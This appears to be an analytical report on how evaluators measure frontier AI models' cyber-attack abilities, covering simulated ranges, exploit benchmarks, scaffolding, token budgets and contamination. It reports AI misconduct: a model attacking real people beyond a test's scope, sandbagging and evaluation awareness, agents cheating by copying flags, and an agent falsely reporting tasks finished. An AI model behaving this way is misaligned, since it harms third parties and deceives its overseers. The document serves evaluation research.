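AISI ran the models with their cyber safeguards off and used a pre-release version of GPT-6.2 Astra. According to Thesis9, OpenAI told The Guardian that it then launched the model with tighter safeguards.

A configuration error also gave the models more access than AISI intended. They could reach protected internal systems without first breaking into the machines that faced the outside. They still had no credentials, but AISI treats the runs as if the attacker already had a foothold. The break-ins are therefore poor evidence about getting in from outside, though they are still informative because real companies make configuration mistakes too. In the next version, AISI plans to test attacks that start outside the network separately from those that start inside it.

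Zero Energy's security software ran automatically, but no person or AI system was watching for intruders or responding to them. This is probably the most important gap. A median run of 15 hours, or nearly 43 for the older model, might give a competent security team plenty of time to notice something odd and disconnect a machine, but an attack that begins on a Friday evening could be over before anyone looks. The test can't show whether a team would catch the agents in time, because it had no defenders and the agents had no reason to avoid detection.

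The simulated network also differed from a real one in more technical ways. AISI turned off a group of Windows protections, including one for stored credentials, because they didn't work well on the simulated machines. The systems also lacked security updates from September 2026 onwards, and AISI tested GPT-6.2 Astra in the second week of November. Both differences probably helped the attacker, but it is unclear how much.

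The network's small size and simplicity could have made the agents' task easier or harder. It had no cloud services, no real users and none of the forgotten old systems that accumulate in most organisations. A larger and messier network would have given the agents more to explore, but also more weak points and more people to deceive.

AISI calls the results "a floor, not a ceiling", because a better scaffold, a larger budget or a human guide might improve them. The agents also had no internet access, so they couldn't look anything up. (AISI has disclosed that in an earlier evaluation with internet access, agents took unsanctioned action against real people and organisations.) GPT-5.6 Sol might likewise have succeeded with more time, more tokens or different prompts. For the two Astra models, though, the floor applies only to this network in this configuration. Their success rate could well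 have been lower with a security team on duty and the configuration error fixed.

### How much a dozen runs can show

Range runs are slow and expensive, so evaluators usually report about ten, which is enough for some conclusions but far too few for others.

Take GPT-6.2 Astra's 12 successes in 12 runs. They don't prove that it would succeed every time. If its true success rate were 90%, it would still have a 28% chance of 12 successes in a row (0.9 to the power of 12). If the true rate were 50%, the chance would be about 1 in 4,000. The usual convention is to reject any rate that would produce such a good result less than 5% of the time. The lowest rate that survives is the one for which

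p¹² = 0.05, so p = 0.05^(1/12) ≈ 0.78.

The 12 successes therefore support a true rate of at least about 78% (a one-sided 95% lower bound). The table applies the same method to the main results from AISI's ranges.

| Range | Model | Completed runs that succeeded | Lower bound on the true rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Last Ones | Mythos Preview, earlier version | 3 of 10 | 9% |
| The Last Ones | Mythos Preview, newer version | 6 of 10 | 30% |
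| The Last Ones | GPT-5.5 | 3 of 10 | 9% |
| Cooling Tower | Mythos Preview, newer version | 3 of 10 | 9% |
| Zero Energy | GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 | 76% |
| Zero Energy | GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 78% |

Counting GPT-6 Astra's interrupted run as a failure would reduce the lower bound from 76% to 66%, but the model would still be a reliable attacker on this network.

Ten runs per model are too few to establish small differences between models. GPT-5.5 is reported to have succeeded on The Last Ones in 2 of 10 runs and also in 3 of 10, and these figures are not statistically distinguishable. The two-sided 95% confidence interval for the true success rate is about 3% to 56% for 2 of 10, and about 7% to 65% for 3 of 10. If two equally good models ran ten times each and succeeded five times in total, one would have to come out ahead because five is odd, and the score would be 3 to 2 about 70%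 of the time. A score of 3 against 2 is therefore weak evidence that Mythos Preview is better than GPT-5.5.

Even the improvement from 3 of 10 to 6 of 10 between the two versions of Mythos Preview could be chance. Two equally good models with nine successes between them would produce a gap at least that large more than a third of the time. The newer version also completed Cooling Tower, where the earlier one had failed, which is better evidence that it is stronger.

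To have a good (80%) chance of detecting a real difference between success rates of 20% and 30%, evaluators would need nearly 300 runs of each model, far more than anyone does. At $85 a run, that would cost about $25,000 per model, which is modest by the standards of AI development, but the difference may not matter much. For judging the danger to an undefended network, the important change was from never succeeding to sometimes succeeding, because an attacker who can retry freely and succeeds 30% of the time has a 96% chance of at least one success in nine attempts.

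More runs also wouldn't reduce the largest uncertainty in the Zero Energy result. The 78% bound applies to repeated attempts on one network, and all 12 runs could have depended on the same lucky feature of its design. To estimate how often GPT-6.2 Astra could break into hardened networks in general, AISI would need to test it on many of them, and each may take months to build.

### CyScenarioBench

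Irregular's benchmark uses ten varied full attack scenarios, so its results depend less on any single network. Irregular's *CyScenarioBench* describes how its researchers build each one. They study a real incident, identify the choices the attackers faced and arrange these in an attack tree, a diagram of the possible routes to a goal with the conditions for each step. They then build a new network around the tree. The scenarios are private, so they shouldn't be in a model's training data.

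Irregular runs its tests at three levels. At the lowest, the model performs a single task. At the next, it follows one branch of the tree through several steps. At the highest, it attempts the full attack, which has several possible routes and obstacles. Irregular records whether the model succeeds and, if it fails, how, for example by losing track of what it has done, choosing the wrong branch or making a plan that leads to a dead end.

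Unlike AISI's ranges, the environments also include simulated employees who respond to attempts to deceive them, monitoring tools that react to what the attacker does, and, in some scenarios, recorded meetings from which the model has to extract information. Some of the employees are more wary than others.

Irregular reports that GPT-6 Astra averaged 59% on these scenarios, more than double GPT-5.6 Sol's 27%. Astra solved nine of the ten at least once, including one that no OpenAI model had solved before. The number solved at least once is more relevant to an attacker who can keep trying, while the average is more relevant if the attacker may get only one chance before the defenders react.

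Irregular says that models often do well on separate tasks but then fail to put them in order or to repair their own mistakes. It argues that single-task tests hide these failures and "therefore underestimate operational risk". This seems backwards. If a model can do the parts but can't combine them, its scores on the parts overstate how dangerous it is as an autonomous attacker. Single-task tests would underestimate the risk only if they missed some ability that appears in longer work, such as finding another route when the first one fails. They may well miss such abilities, but the failures Irregular describes are not evidence that they do.

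The company acknowledges that its simulated environments can't fully reproduce the complexity and human behaviour of a working organisation, and that its tools for measuring how errors build up are still coarse. CyScenarioBench also doesn't yet comprehensively test several agents working together, which may be a serious omission because an attacker with a large budget has no reason to run only one agent.

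### FrontierCyber and real targets

Irregular's FrontierCyber gives the agent real, current software and hardware instead of a simulation. Each challenge has a security objective that the evaluators can verify, but no planted vulnerability and no known route to that objective. Some challenges require the agent to discover a zero-day. In others, it can use a one-day but must get it to work in a realistic configuration.

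Irregular gave GPT-6 Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol the same 226 challenges. Astra solved 86 and Sol solved 34. The table shows their success rates by the difficulty Irregular had predicted.

| Predicted difficulty | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | 14% | 63% |
| Medium | 15% | 30% |
| Hard | 17% | 39% |
| Elite | 0% | 0% |

The improvement is large at every level below Elite. But Sol did slightly better on the Hard challenges than on the Easy ones, and Astra did better on Hard than on Medium. Irregular's predictions evidently don't match how difficult the challenges are for these models, at least in the middle of the scale, so it is risky to treat "Hard" or "Elite" as a fixed level that a model has or hasn't reached.

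Both models failed every Elite challenge but regularly succeeded on the rest, which is still informative. How informative it is depends on the number of Elite challenges, which Irregular doesn't state. With ten, for example, a true success rate as high as 26% could still have produced no successes.

During these tests, Astra found several previously unknown vulnerabilities that Sol had missed. One affected a widely used open-source database, including its latest release, and let an attacker run commands on the server. Another, on an up-to-date mobile device, let an app with permission only to read text messages change or delete them. Irregular is reporting the vulnerabilities to the companies and projects responsible.

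Tests on real products may not use their normal settings, however. Astra also found a flaw in a common browser's JavaScript engine and used it to run its own code, but Irregular had switched off the browser's content sandbox for the test. Under normal settings, an attacker would need a second vulnerability to escape the sandbox. The ExploitBench results from May showed that this second step can be the hardest.

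Irregular concludes that Astra could not successfully attack fully hardened targets, while AISI found that the same model could take over a hardened network every time. Both findings can be true because "hardened" covers different things. Specialist security teams may have spent years protecting a fairly narrow set of ways into a product such as a phone or a browser. A company network joins many products, and an attacker can look for a mistake in any of them or in how they connect. Zero Energy also had some protections turned off and a configuration error that helped the attacker. In OpenAI's own tests, Astra produced working exploits for a hardened browser and operating system, but experts were directing the model.

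### What simulated and real targets leave out

A range can cover a whole attack, but only on an invented network. Its designers decide what the simulated company runs, how carefully it is set up and which mistakes it has made. If they plant a weak path, the range may be easier to attack than a well-run network, and if they try to remove every weakness, it may be harder than an average one. Designers also have trouble keeping up with the models' progress. AISI expected Zero Energy to last much longer, but the two Astra models solved it the first time AISI used it.

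Testing on real software avoids the problem of invented weaknesses, but a test on one product leaves out most of the steps in an intrusion. An exploit for a database server is only useful to an attacker who can reach the server and do something with the access. Real products also change as developers fix flaws. Once the flaws Astra found are fixed, the same challenges will be harder for the next model, so a fair comparison needs both models to face the same versions, as Astra and Sol did.

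Evaluators can't simply attack a live company to combine the advantages of both, but they can test systems they own. AISI's *Finding Cloud Misconfigurations with Frontier AI* describes using models to search the institute's own cloud environment for configuration mistakes. This covers some of what Zero Energy leaves out, since most organisations now depend on cloud services. But finding a mistake for the owner to fix is a different task from breaking in through it.

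Irregular keeps its CyScenarioBench scenarios secret to avoid contamination, so outsiders can't rerun the test or look for errors in it. *AgentCyberRange* (2026) is an open set of ranges that combine attacks on real web vulnerabilities with movement through company-like networks. Anyone can check its results, but the developers of future models may train on the published material, deliberately or not. The leading systems in its tests completed a fair share of the tasks, found vulnerabilities outside the intended set, and changed their attack code to get past defences on individual machines.

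The most serious omission from AISI's ranges is active defenders, and Irregular's suite of 22 short tasks gives some idea of why this matters. GPT-6 Astra's average success rate was 100% on simulated network attacks, against 94% for GPT-5.6 Sol, and 100% on finding and exploiting vulnerabilities, against 85%. On evasion, which means getting past defences without detection, Astra scored 52% and Sol 51%. The suite is small, so the evasion scores are rough, but they suggest that Astra's large advantage on undefended or lightly defended networks may shrink when someone is trying to stop it.

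## How the framing of a task changes the result

The framing of a task covers what the agent is told about the target, the purpose and rules it is given, how much help it gets and which safeguards are left on. Framing can matter as much as the choice of model. Depending on the framing, one model in the tests below breaks into either 3 or 37 of 40 networks, and another produces either 120 working exploits or none. Evaluators therefore need to report the framing with the score.

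### Information about the flaw

In a 2024 study by Fang, Kang and colleagues, a GPT-4 agent exploited 13 of 15 one-day vulnerabilities (87%) when it could read the public description of each one. Without the descriptions, the same model exploited only one of the 15 (7%). The 87% rate therefore applies to attackers who exploit flaws that someone else has published, and it is poor evidence that GPT-4 could find new ones.

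For each ExploitGym task, Wang and colleagues can independently include or withhold the description, the input that triggers the flaw, and the patch, which allows eight combinations. They published results for only one, in which they supplied the description and the input but withheld the patch, so their results don't show how much each item affects an agent's performance.

Task descriptions also differ in how much they reveal. Some of ExploitGym's Linux kernel tasks come from kernelCTF, a Google programme whose entrants submit a full exploit and a detailed explanation of it. Wang and colleagues removed the exploitation details from these explanations and reduced each exploit to an input that only triggers the flaw. For the other kernel tasks, the description comes from an automated bug report and a crash log.

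*AgentXploit* (Liang, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) directly measured how much a description of the flaw helps an agent. Its benchmark, AgentXploit-Bench, has 72 publicly known vulnerabilities from 12 open-source projects for building or running AI agents, and each can be given to an agent in three ways. In analysis-only mode, the agent reads the source code and has to identify the flaw without running anything. In exploit-only mode, it gets a description of the flaw and has to make an attack work. In end-to-end mode, it has to find the flaw and exploit it without a description. A separate program checks whether each attack succeeded.

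The researchers' own system, AgentXploit, uses OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex. On average over three runs, it identified 71.8% of the flaws in analysis-only mode and exploited 88.0% in exploit-only mode, but 59.3% end to end.

Most of the drop from 88% to 59% comes from failing to find the flaw. In one end-to-end run, Liang and colleagues traced each of the 29 failures to its cause. The system never found the flaw in 20 cases, and found it but failed to exploit it in the other nine. It exploited 43 of the 52 flaws it found, or 83%, not far below the 88% it achieved when given a description.

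A description also spares the agent false leads. The researchers checked all five candidate flaws that the system reported for one project and found that two were wrong. Five is too few to estimate a general error rate, but an attacker without a description would have to spend time on such mistakes.

The table compares what the agent gets in each of these settings.

| Setting | Supplied | Left to the agent |
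|---|---|---|
| ExploitGym, default | Source code, description, input that triggers the flaw | Exploiting it |
| ExploitBench | Source code, short description, patch | Triggering the flaw and exploiting it |
| AgentXploit-Bench, exploit-only | Source code, description, objective of the attack | Exploiting it |
| AgentXploit-Bench, analysis-only | Source code | Finding the flaw |
| AgentXploit-Bench, end-to-end | Source code and a running copy | Finding the flaw and exploiting it |

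The exploit-only figure is the relevant one for attackers who use published flaws, while the end-to-end figure better reflects the work of someone looking for zero-days. Even the end-to-end mode is easier than a real search, because Liang and colleagues included a vulnerability only after confirming that a known exploit worked on it, so there was always something to find. A real attacker may spend days on a program with no usable flaw. The researchers compare the setting to a developer's audit before release and say it doesn't represent a typical outside attacker.

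### Help during the task

Evaluators can also help the agent while it works. Lee and Brumley ran every model on ExploitBench with and without automatic reminders, which they call coaching. The software prompted the agent when it had gone fifty turns without submitting anything for grading, when it had used three-quarters of its turns, and when it stopped with turns remaining.

The reminders helped GPT-5.5 and hurt Gemini 3.1 Pro, which reversed their ranking at gaining some control inside V8's sandbox. Gemini's technical failures roughly tripled and cut many runs short. It also reached the faulty code, the easiest tier, on only 29 bugs instead of 40, so its decline probably has little to do with its skill at exploitation.

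The effect on Mythos Preview was mixed. It got past the sandbox on 27 bugs instead of 21, but achieved full code execution on two fewer, and the average cost of a run rose from $204 to $299. The reminder at three-quarters of the turns was to focus on the best result still within reach and start nothing new, which might explain why the agent got further on more bugs but finished fewer. With three runs per bug, though, a difference of two could easily be chance.

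When GPT-5.5 ran in Codex, it gained some control inside the sandbox on 20 bugs, almost as many as with reminders. It achieved code execution on one bug. In the standard setup, it had already earned every flag except the last on that bug, so Codex helped it finish a nearly complete exploit. The researchers did not test the other models in their developers' own software, so it is unclear whether those models would have gained as much.

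The software around a model made a far larger difference in a Carnegie Mellon University and Anthropic study of network attacks. In *Incalmo*, Singer, Lucas and colleagues (2025) built 40 simulated networks of 22 to 50 hosts and counted an attack as successful if the agent reached at least one critical machine or set of data. The best existing system they tried, which gave Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 a command line and instructions written with an expert's help, succeeded on 3 of the 40 networks.

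The researchers found that such systems failed because the models wasted effort on irrelevant work, were hindered by the growing record of the attack, and made mistakes carrying out their own plans. The command-line agent correctly completed only 1% to 30% of the required tasks, depending on the model.

Singer and colleagues then put a layer of software, Incalmo, between the model and the network. The model chooses from a set of high-level actions, and specialised programs carry them out and track what the attack has gained so far. With Incalmo, Sonnet 4 succeeded on 37 of the 40 networks. The successful attacks took 12 to 54 minutes and cost at most $15 each. Even Haiku 3.5, a much smaller model, succeeded on most of the networks.

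Much of the expertise was in the programs that carried out Sonnet 4's decisions, so this doesn't mean the model itself was an expert attacker. But those programs probably weren't enough on their own. Caldera, an established tool with over 1,000 ready-made actions and no language model, made little progress on the ten networks where the researchers tried it, although the comparison isn't clean because its actions differ from Incalmo's. For judging risk, the 37 matters more than the 3, at least for networks with known vulnerabilities, the only kind Incalmo was designed to exploit. The researchers have published the code, so an attacker wouldn't have to build the layer.

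Extra software probably helped so much here because the models were failing at routine work that ordinary programs can do reliably. On ExploitBench, they were failing at the reasoning needed to escape V8's sandbox, which a reminder to keep going can't provide. The benefit of extra software may also shrink as models improve. By April 2026, Mythos Preview, running in a simple loop with standard security tools, could finish The Last Ones, a network of about 20 hosts.

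AgentXploit-Bench shows a smaller effect. AgentXploit gives the search and the attack to two separate agents, and the first passes the second a written report. AgentXploit succeeded on 59.3% of the tasks end to end, against 38.4% for Codex with the same model. It also used far more tokens, but Codex reached only 46.3% when Liang and colleagues allowed it as many. They caution that the two systems differ in several other ways, so the written report may not explain the gap.

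Small differences in setup can affect a comparison even when evaluators try to treat every model alike. In ExploitGym's main runs, all the agents got the same instructions except Mythos Preview, which got an additional file. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that a single set of instructions may favour one model, and that tailoring them to each model might raise success rates. They don't report how Mythos Preview did without the extra file, so the file could account for some of its lead over GPT-5.5.

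### Purpose, permission and safeguards

ExploitGym's instructions state the goal openly. What the agent can then do depends partly on who is asking, because turning the filters off required approval under OpenAI's Trusted Access for Cyber and Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program. Wang and colleagues ran their main tests with the filters off, but the models' trained refusals remained.

Those refusals had little effect on the scores. GPT-5.4 succeeded on 54 of the 862 tasks it didn't refuse, or about 6%. If it had done equally well on the 36 it refused, it would have gained about two successes. GLM-5.1, with 23 refusals, succeeded so rarely that it would probably have gained none. The refused tasks may have been unusual, but even a much higher success rate on them would have left GPT-5.4 well behind GPT-5.5.

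Filters had a much larger effect. With OpenAI's default filters on, GPT-5.5 went from 120 working exploits to none. The filters blocked 88.2% of attempts before the agent used a tool, and the rest after an average of 4.4 requests.

This is good evidence that the filters detect openly stated requests for an exploit. That is the easiest case, because the instructions identified a vulnerability and told the agent to exploit it. The result doesn't show how well the filters perform when the goal is unstated or split across requests.

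It also shows that the filters didn't distinguish legitimate purposes from illegitimate ones, since they blocked academic researchers working on vulnerabilities that had already been patched. Permission for this kind of work depended on having an approved account, so a published score needs to specify the level of access as well as the model.

Singer and colleagues couldn't test OpenAI's o-series models or GPT-5 because a safeguard in the public interface stopped those models from carrying out attacks. They left the models out of the results. If they had recorded zeros instead, some of the strongest models of 2025 would have appeared among the weakest.

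### Cannot, will not or gave up early

An agent may fail a run because it lacks the skill, because a safeguard stopped it, or because it quit too soon. The record of the run usually helps to tell these causes apart. A trained refusal appears in the model's answer, a filter leaves a blocked request, and an agent that quit too soon leaves part of its budget unspent.

Liang and colleagues sorted all 216 of Codex's standard runs (72 tasks, three times each) by how they ended.

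| How the run ended | Runs | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Confirmed success | 83 | 38.4% |
| Agent declared itself finished without success | 92 | 42.6% |
| Budget ran out | 29 | 13.4% |
| Tool or runtime error | 12 | 5.6% |

Of the 92 runs that Codex wrongly reported as finished, 88 had budget left, and the median run had 42% left. The overall failure rate of 62% therefore reflects Codex's tendency to stop early as well as its skill.

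Liang and colleagues ran the test again, told the agent to continue instead of stopping early, and gave it four times the budget. The number of successes rose from 83 to 99. The instruction probably accounts for a good part of the gain, since only 29 of the original runs had exhausted their budget, but the researchers changed both things at once. Most of the 92 runs that had stopped early evidently needed more than an instruction to continue, since the number of successes rose by only 16.

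Stopping early is sometimes correct. On ExploitGym, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro often stopped after judging that a vulnerability couldn't be exploited, and for some tasks they may have been right. Evaluators can check these judgements on tasks that another agent has solved, since an agent that calls such a task impossible is wrong. Opus 4.7's results are also harder to interpret because Wang and colleagues ran it below its highest reasoning setting, while the older Opus 4.6 ran at its highest. They chose the lower setting because Opus 4.7 stopped early so often.

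Comparing results at different levels of information also helps explain a failure. If an agent fails end to end but succeeds when given a description of the flaw, it can exploit the flaw but couldn't find it. The agent probably lacks the skill, at least with that scaffold, if it fails a task that others have solved even with a description, the filters off and an instruction to continue.

Evaluators usually measure capability with safeguards off. With the filters on, GPT-5.5 would have scored zero on ExploitGym, and so would a model with no hacking ability. Developers also need to know what a model can do before they can decide how strong its safeguards have to be. In addition, a safeguard may fail or change after release, and the model would still have the skill to carry out attacks.

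Turning safeguards off also creates a risk, however, because it removes one of the things that would stop an agent from attacking the wrong target.

### Suspicion of being tested

In July 2026, AISI gave Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 a capture-the-flag challenge on a simulated network, with internet access and without the cyber safeguards. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in 9 of 43 runs, the model went beyond the scope of the test and took actions that affected real people and organisations. AISI has since stopped allowing internet access by default in its cyber tests.

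Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues recreated the test in simulation for AISI to find out why (*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, 2026). The model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that the people it was attacking were part of the simulation. But it also often attacked in situations where, when the researchers asked it directly, it answered that an attack would harm real people, so a sincere belief that nothing was real can't be the whole explanation. The researchers found similar behaviour in models from other developers.

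If an agent attacks more readily because it thinks its targets are simulated, a test may overstate how willing it would be to attack targets it believed were real. A test could also understate the danger an agent poses. *Evaluation Awareness* (O'Brien) describes how a model that recognises a test may deliberately underperform to appear less dangerous, which researchers call sandbagging. This would be the hardest kind of "will not" to detect, because the agent wouldn't refuse and might use its whole budget, so its record could look just like that of an agent without the skill.

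Recent models can often tell a test from real use, and O'Brien writes that OpenAI, Anthropic and the evaluator Apollo Research have shown that leading models do this with high reliability. A model's written reasoning may reveal how it interprets a test, but AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that several properties that make AI systems possible to monitor are weakening. A model that recognises a test may not behave differently in it.

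Anthropic has looked for such a difference by examining the model's internal workings during automated audits of its behaviour, to find cases where awareness of a test appeared to shape a concrete choice. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) cites such cases in 43% of transcripts for Mythos 5.2, 36% for Opus 5.5 and 32% for Opus 5. The post objects that Anthropic gives little or no estimate of the size or direction of the effect on the model's behaviour. That is a serious gap, because 43% could mean that the model was slightly more cautious in many tests or that it behaved quite differently in them.

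The 43% comes from audits of behaviour, not a test of hacking skill, so it isn't evidence that Mythos 5.2 hides what it can do. Evaluators could estimate the effect on a cyber score by giving a model versions of the same task that look more and less like a test, then comparing the results. Capture-the-flag puzzles don't suit this well, because a hidden value makes it obvious that the task is a test. Zero Energy's flag was less conspicuous because it was the administrator's password, which a real intruder would also want.

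## How budgets, leaked answers and shortcuts distort scores

An agent's score can be too low because it ran out of time or tokens on tasks it might have finished, or too high because it remembered a solution, looked one up or tampered with the test, and so passed tasks it couldn't otherwise have solved. Both errors can affect the same benchmark, and they don't necessarily cancel out.

### Token and time limits

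Evaluators set a budget for each run to control costs and give every model the same chance. Until recently these budgets made little difference, because many agents lost track of their work or couldn't recover from a failure, and got stuck well before the budget ran out.

AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, published in March 2026, reports that this began to change with models from November 2025. AISI and Irregular each ran some of their private cyber tasks with budgets of up to 50 million tokens per attempt at AISI and 1,000 turns at Irregular. Recent models benefited from budgets 10 to 50 times larger than evaluators usually allow. They solved about 8% of AISI's tasks only after the limit rose from 10 million tokens to 50 million.

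The success rate rose roughly with the logarithm of the budget, so each doubling added about the same number of percentage points. AISI gives the example of a model that succeeds 5% of the time with 2 million tokens and might reach 30% with 50 million. That is a 25-fold increase, or about 4.6 doublings, so each doubling would add a little over five points. The last five points would take about 25 million tokens, half the total budget.

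In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, AISI tested ten models on 71 capture-the-flag tasks under the 50-million-token limit, with five attempts at each task. All ten models were still improving at the limit, meaning that their success rates were rising by at least one percentage point per tenfold increase in tokens, measured over the last doubling. That doubling had to add only 0.3 points to meet this threshold, so some models may have been close to levelling off.

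Newer models gained more from large budgets than older ones did. They solved harder tasks, and they solved the tasks within their reach more consistently. A tight limit therefore lowers a new model's score much more than an old one's, which makes progress between generations look smaller than it is.

ExploitGym shows the same effect with time instead of tokens. In the main runs, which had a two-hour limit, GPT-5.5 ran out of time on 36% of the tasks and Mythos Preview on 24%. Wang and colleagues then gave Mythos Preview and Claude Opus 4.6 up to six hours per task. Opus 4.6 levelled off within 30 minutes, at about 15 exploits, while Mythos Preview kept adding exploits well past two hours and showed no clear plateau.

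The extra hours seem to have mattered a good deal. Based on the overlaps that Wang and colleagues report, the models together exploited 190 different tasks in the two-hour runs, and 239 when the six-hour runs are included. Most of the additional 49 presumably came from Mythos Preview, though some might have come from having a second try at the task, not from the longer limit. GPT-5.5 had run out of time more often than Mythos Preview, but the researchers left it out of the six-hour runs because of the cost, so it is unknown which of the two would have led with six hours each.

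Even six hours can be far too short for a hard target. When OpenAI tested GPT-6 Astra on a hardened browser, the model took 29 hours to produce a working chain of exploits, so a six-hour limit would have recorded a failure. The version it attacked turned out to lack some of the production defences, and the model needed another 12 hours to adapt the chain to the official release. Experts supervised the run for safety but were not allowed to contribute ideas.

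Single runs are cheap enough that cost does little to justify tight limits. At 50 million tokens, AISI's runs cost about $10 on average and never more than $60. The expense comes from repeating them across many tasks and models. Irregular proposes choosing the budget by cost per success, which is the total cost of all attempts divided by the number that succeed. Cost per success is high with a very small budget because almost nothing succeeds. It falls as the budget grows, then rises again once most of the extra tokens go to runs that have already gone wrong. The lowest cost per success is a good guide to what an attack would cost an efficient attacker. But evaluators need a larger budget than the one that gives this minimum to find out whether a model can do a task at all.

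### Repeated attempts

An attacker who fails can often try again. If each attempt succeeds with probability p and the attempts are independent, the chance that all k of them fail is (1 − p)^k, so the chance of at least one success is

1 − (1 − p)^k.

Suppose a model breaks into a system 5% of the time. In 20 attempts it has a 64% chance of getting in at least once, and in 60 attempts a 95% chance. At $10 each, those 60 attempts would cost $600. So a 5% success rate in a table of results is little reassurance if failed attempts don't alert anyone and the attacker loses only the money spent on them.

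The formula applies to one task with a fixed success rate, so evaluators can't safely apply it to an average over many tasks. A model that always solves half of its tasks and never solves the other half averages 50%, and it will still have solved only half of them after a hundred attempts at each.

OpenAI's results on SRE-Bench show how large the error can be. This benchmark tests reverse engineering, or working out what a compiled program does without its source code. The table compares the share of tasks each model solved in four attempts with the share the formula predicts from its average on a single attempt.

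| Model | Solved in one attempt | Formula's prediction for four | Solved within four attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 55.9% | 96.2% | 68.7% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 88.0% | 99.98% | 99.2% |

Sol did far worse than the prediction because its failures were concentrated on tasks it could rarely or never solve, while Astra had almost no such tasks left. Another hundred attempts would probably have given Sol a few more successes at most.

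Evaluators can also spend a fixed number of tokens on one long attempt or on several short ones. In AISI's tests outside cybersecurity, splitting the budget helped least on tasks where the agent works in a persistent environment, such as a command line, and builds on what it has already done. Cyber attacks are mostly like this. According to AISI's *More compute, more capability*, models completed The Last Ones, the simulated company network with a 32-step attack, only with budgets of at least 30 million tokens. Thirty attempts of a million tokens each would use the same total but would probably all fail.

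### Cyber time horizons

A model's time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long a human expert would need, at which the model succeeds with a set probability. AISI uses 80%. For example, it estimated that Claude Sonnet 4.5 would succeed 80% of the time on cyber tasks that take an expert 16 minutes. The model itself may take more or less time than the expert.

To calculate horizons, AISI gives every task in its suite of short, self-contained cyber tasks a human completion time. It timed experts on over a third of the tasks and used expert estimates for the rest. It then runs each model with a limit of 2.5 million tokens per task, fits a curve to its success rates, and finds the task length at which the curve crosses 80%. Finally, it fits an exponential trend to the horizons of the most capable models at each date.

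In November 2025, AISI estimated that the horizon was doubling every eight months. By February 2026, its estimate for the period since late 2024 was 4.7 months. A horizon that doubles every d months grows by a factor of 2^(12/d) in a year, so the revision raised the estimated annual growth from a little under threefold to almost sixfold. The estimate doesn't depend much on any one model, since it stays between 4.1 and 5.0 months whichever one is left out.

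Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then did much better than the trend predicted. The suite had six tasks that would take an expert at least eight hours, and Mythos Preview solved all six on every attempt within the 2.5-million-token limit. GPT-5.5 did the same on five and solved the sixth every time once AISI removed the limit. AISI said it couldn't yet tell whether this was a one-off jump or the start of a faster trend.

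Other groups have found similar growth. Results from METR, a non-profit that measures time horizons for software engineering, imply a doubling time of 4.2 months since late 2024. The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find* describes a cyber study by Lyptus Research, which tested ten professional security experts and found a doubling time of 5.7 months since 2024. Lyptus put the horizon of Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3 Codex at about three hours, for a 50% chance of success with a budget of 2 million tokens. This figure can't be compared with AISI's 80% horizon, because a model's 50% horizon is always longer.

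The token limit also affects the horizon. When AISI raised the limit from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens, its estimate for the leading models rose from about 2 hours to about 14, and the trend for models released over the past year became about 60% steeper. A change of that size would shorten a doubling time of 4.7 months to about 2.9, so the measured rate of AI progress depends partly on the test's token limit.

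Fixed limits have this effect because longer tasks need more tokens. AISI found that a task a person could finish in a minute takes an agent thousands of tokens, an hour-long task takes millions, and a week's work takes billions. Token use grows roughly in proportion to the human time, or somewhat more slowly, so if tokens were the only constraint, a 20-fold larger budget should have lengthened the horizon at least 20-fold. The horizon grew about sevenfold, which suggests that on many of the longer tasks the models lacked skill as well as tokens.

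The 14-hour estimate is also shaky. The longest task in the suite AISI used for its earlier trend would take an expert 12 hours, so unless AISI has since added longer ones, the estimate comes from extrapolating beyond the data. AISI had also warned that without the 2.5-million-token limit, success rates were too high to calculate a horizon. We can safely conclude that the leading models can do most cyber tasks of this kind that take an expert a working day, but how much further they can go is mostly guesswork.

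### Contamination and the rebuilt ExploitBench

Contamination means that a test task or its solution was in the model's training data. It is hard to avoid with one-days, because the patch, the bug report and sometimes a full exploit are public before anyone builds the benchmark.

GPT-6 Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, but in one case it succeeded by recalling a different old flaw. OpenAI then built a new version of the benchmark with 20 high-severity V8 vulnerabilities from June to August 2026. OpenAI says all of them became public after Astra's knowledge cutoff, so the model couldn't have learned about them in training. On the new version, OpenAI reports scores of 39.0% for Astra and 5.5% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

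OpenAI changed more than the age of the bugs, so the drop from 100% to 39% can't be attributed to contamination alone. The agents also had to attack official Chrome releases. Some of the 20 vulnerabilities may not allow code execution, so the highest possible score may be below 100%. The scoring also seems stricter. The original benchmark gives full credit for a bug if any of five attempts achieves code execution. On the new one, 39% of 20 would be 7.8 vulnerabilities, so the score can't be a count of bugs solved at least once and is presumably an average.

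A budget also distorted Sol's score on a test meant to correct for contamination. OpenAI attributes the 5.5% to the benchmark's 300-turn limit and says Sol scored 11.5% at similar settings when it hit fewer limits. The higher score reduces Astra's lead from about sevenfold to about threefold.

Even so, the new test is much better evidence than the old one that Astra can exploit flaws it has never seen. Astra also found two zero-days during the evaluation and used them in its exploits. The 39% result could easily have been 20% or 60% with a different selection of vulnerabilities, because the test used only 20, all from one program.

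Contamination also matters less when the question is how much a model could help someone attack old, unpatched software, because remembering old exploits is useful there. The 100% result may fairly reflect that risk, but it is little evidence of how the model would do against a newly published flaw.

An agent with internet access can look up solutions it hasn't memorized. *CTFusion* (2026) compared two versions of an agent on NYU CTF Bench, a public set of capture-the-flag puzzles. The ordinary version solved 12.59% and a version with web access solved 24.07%. The researchers found 71 attempts to cheat in the logs. In 63 of them, the agent copied the flag from an outside source, and in the other eight it found and followed a published solution. One source was a software package that exposed every flag in the benchmark. An agent can also use the web legitimately, for example to read technical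 documentation, so cheating may not explain the whole gain.

Private test sets reduce both problems, but only as long as the material stays secret. OpenAI describes SRE-Bench as free of contamination because its designers wrote the 19 underlying programs privately.

### How often agents cheat

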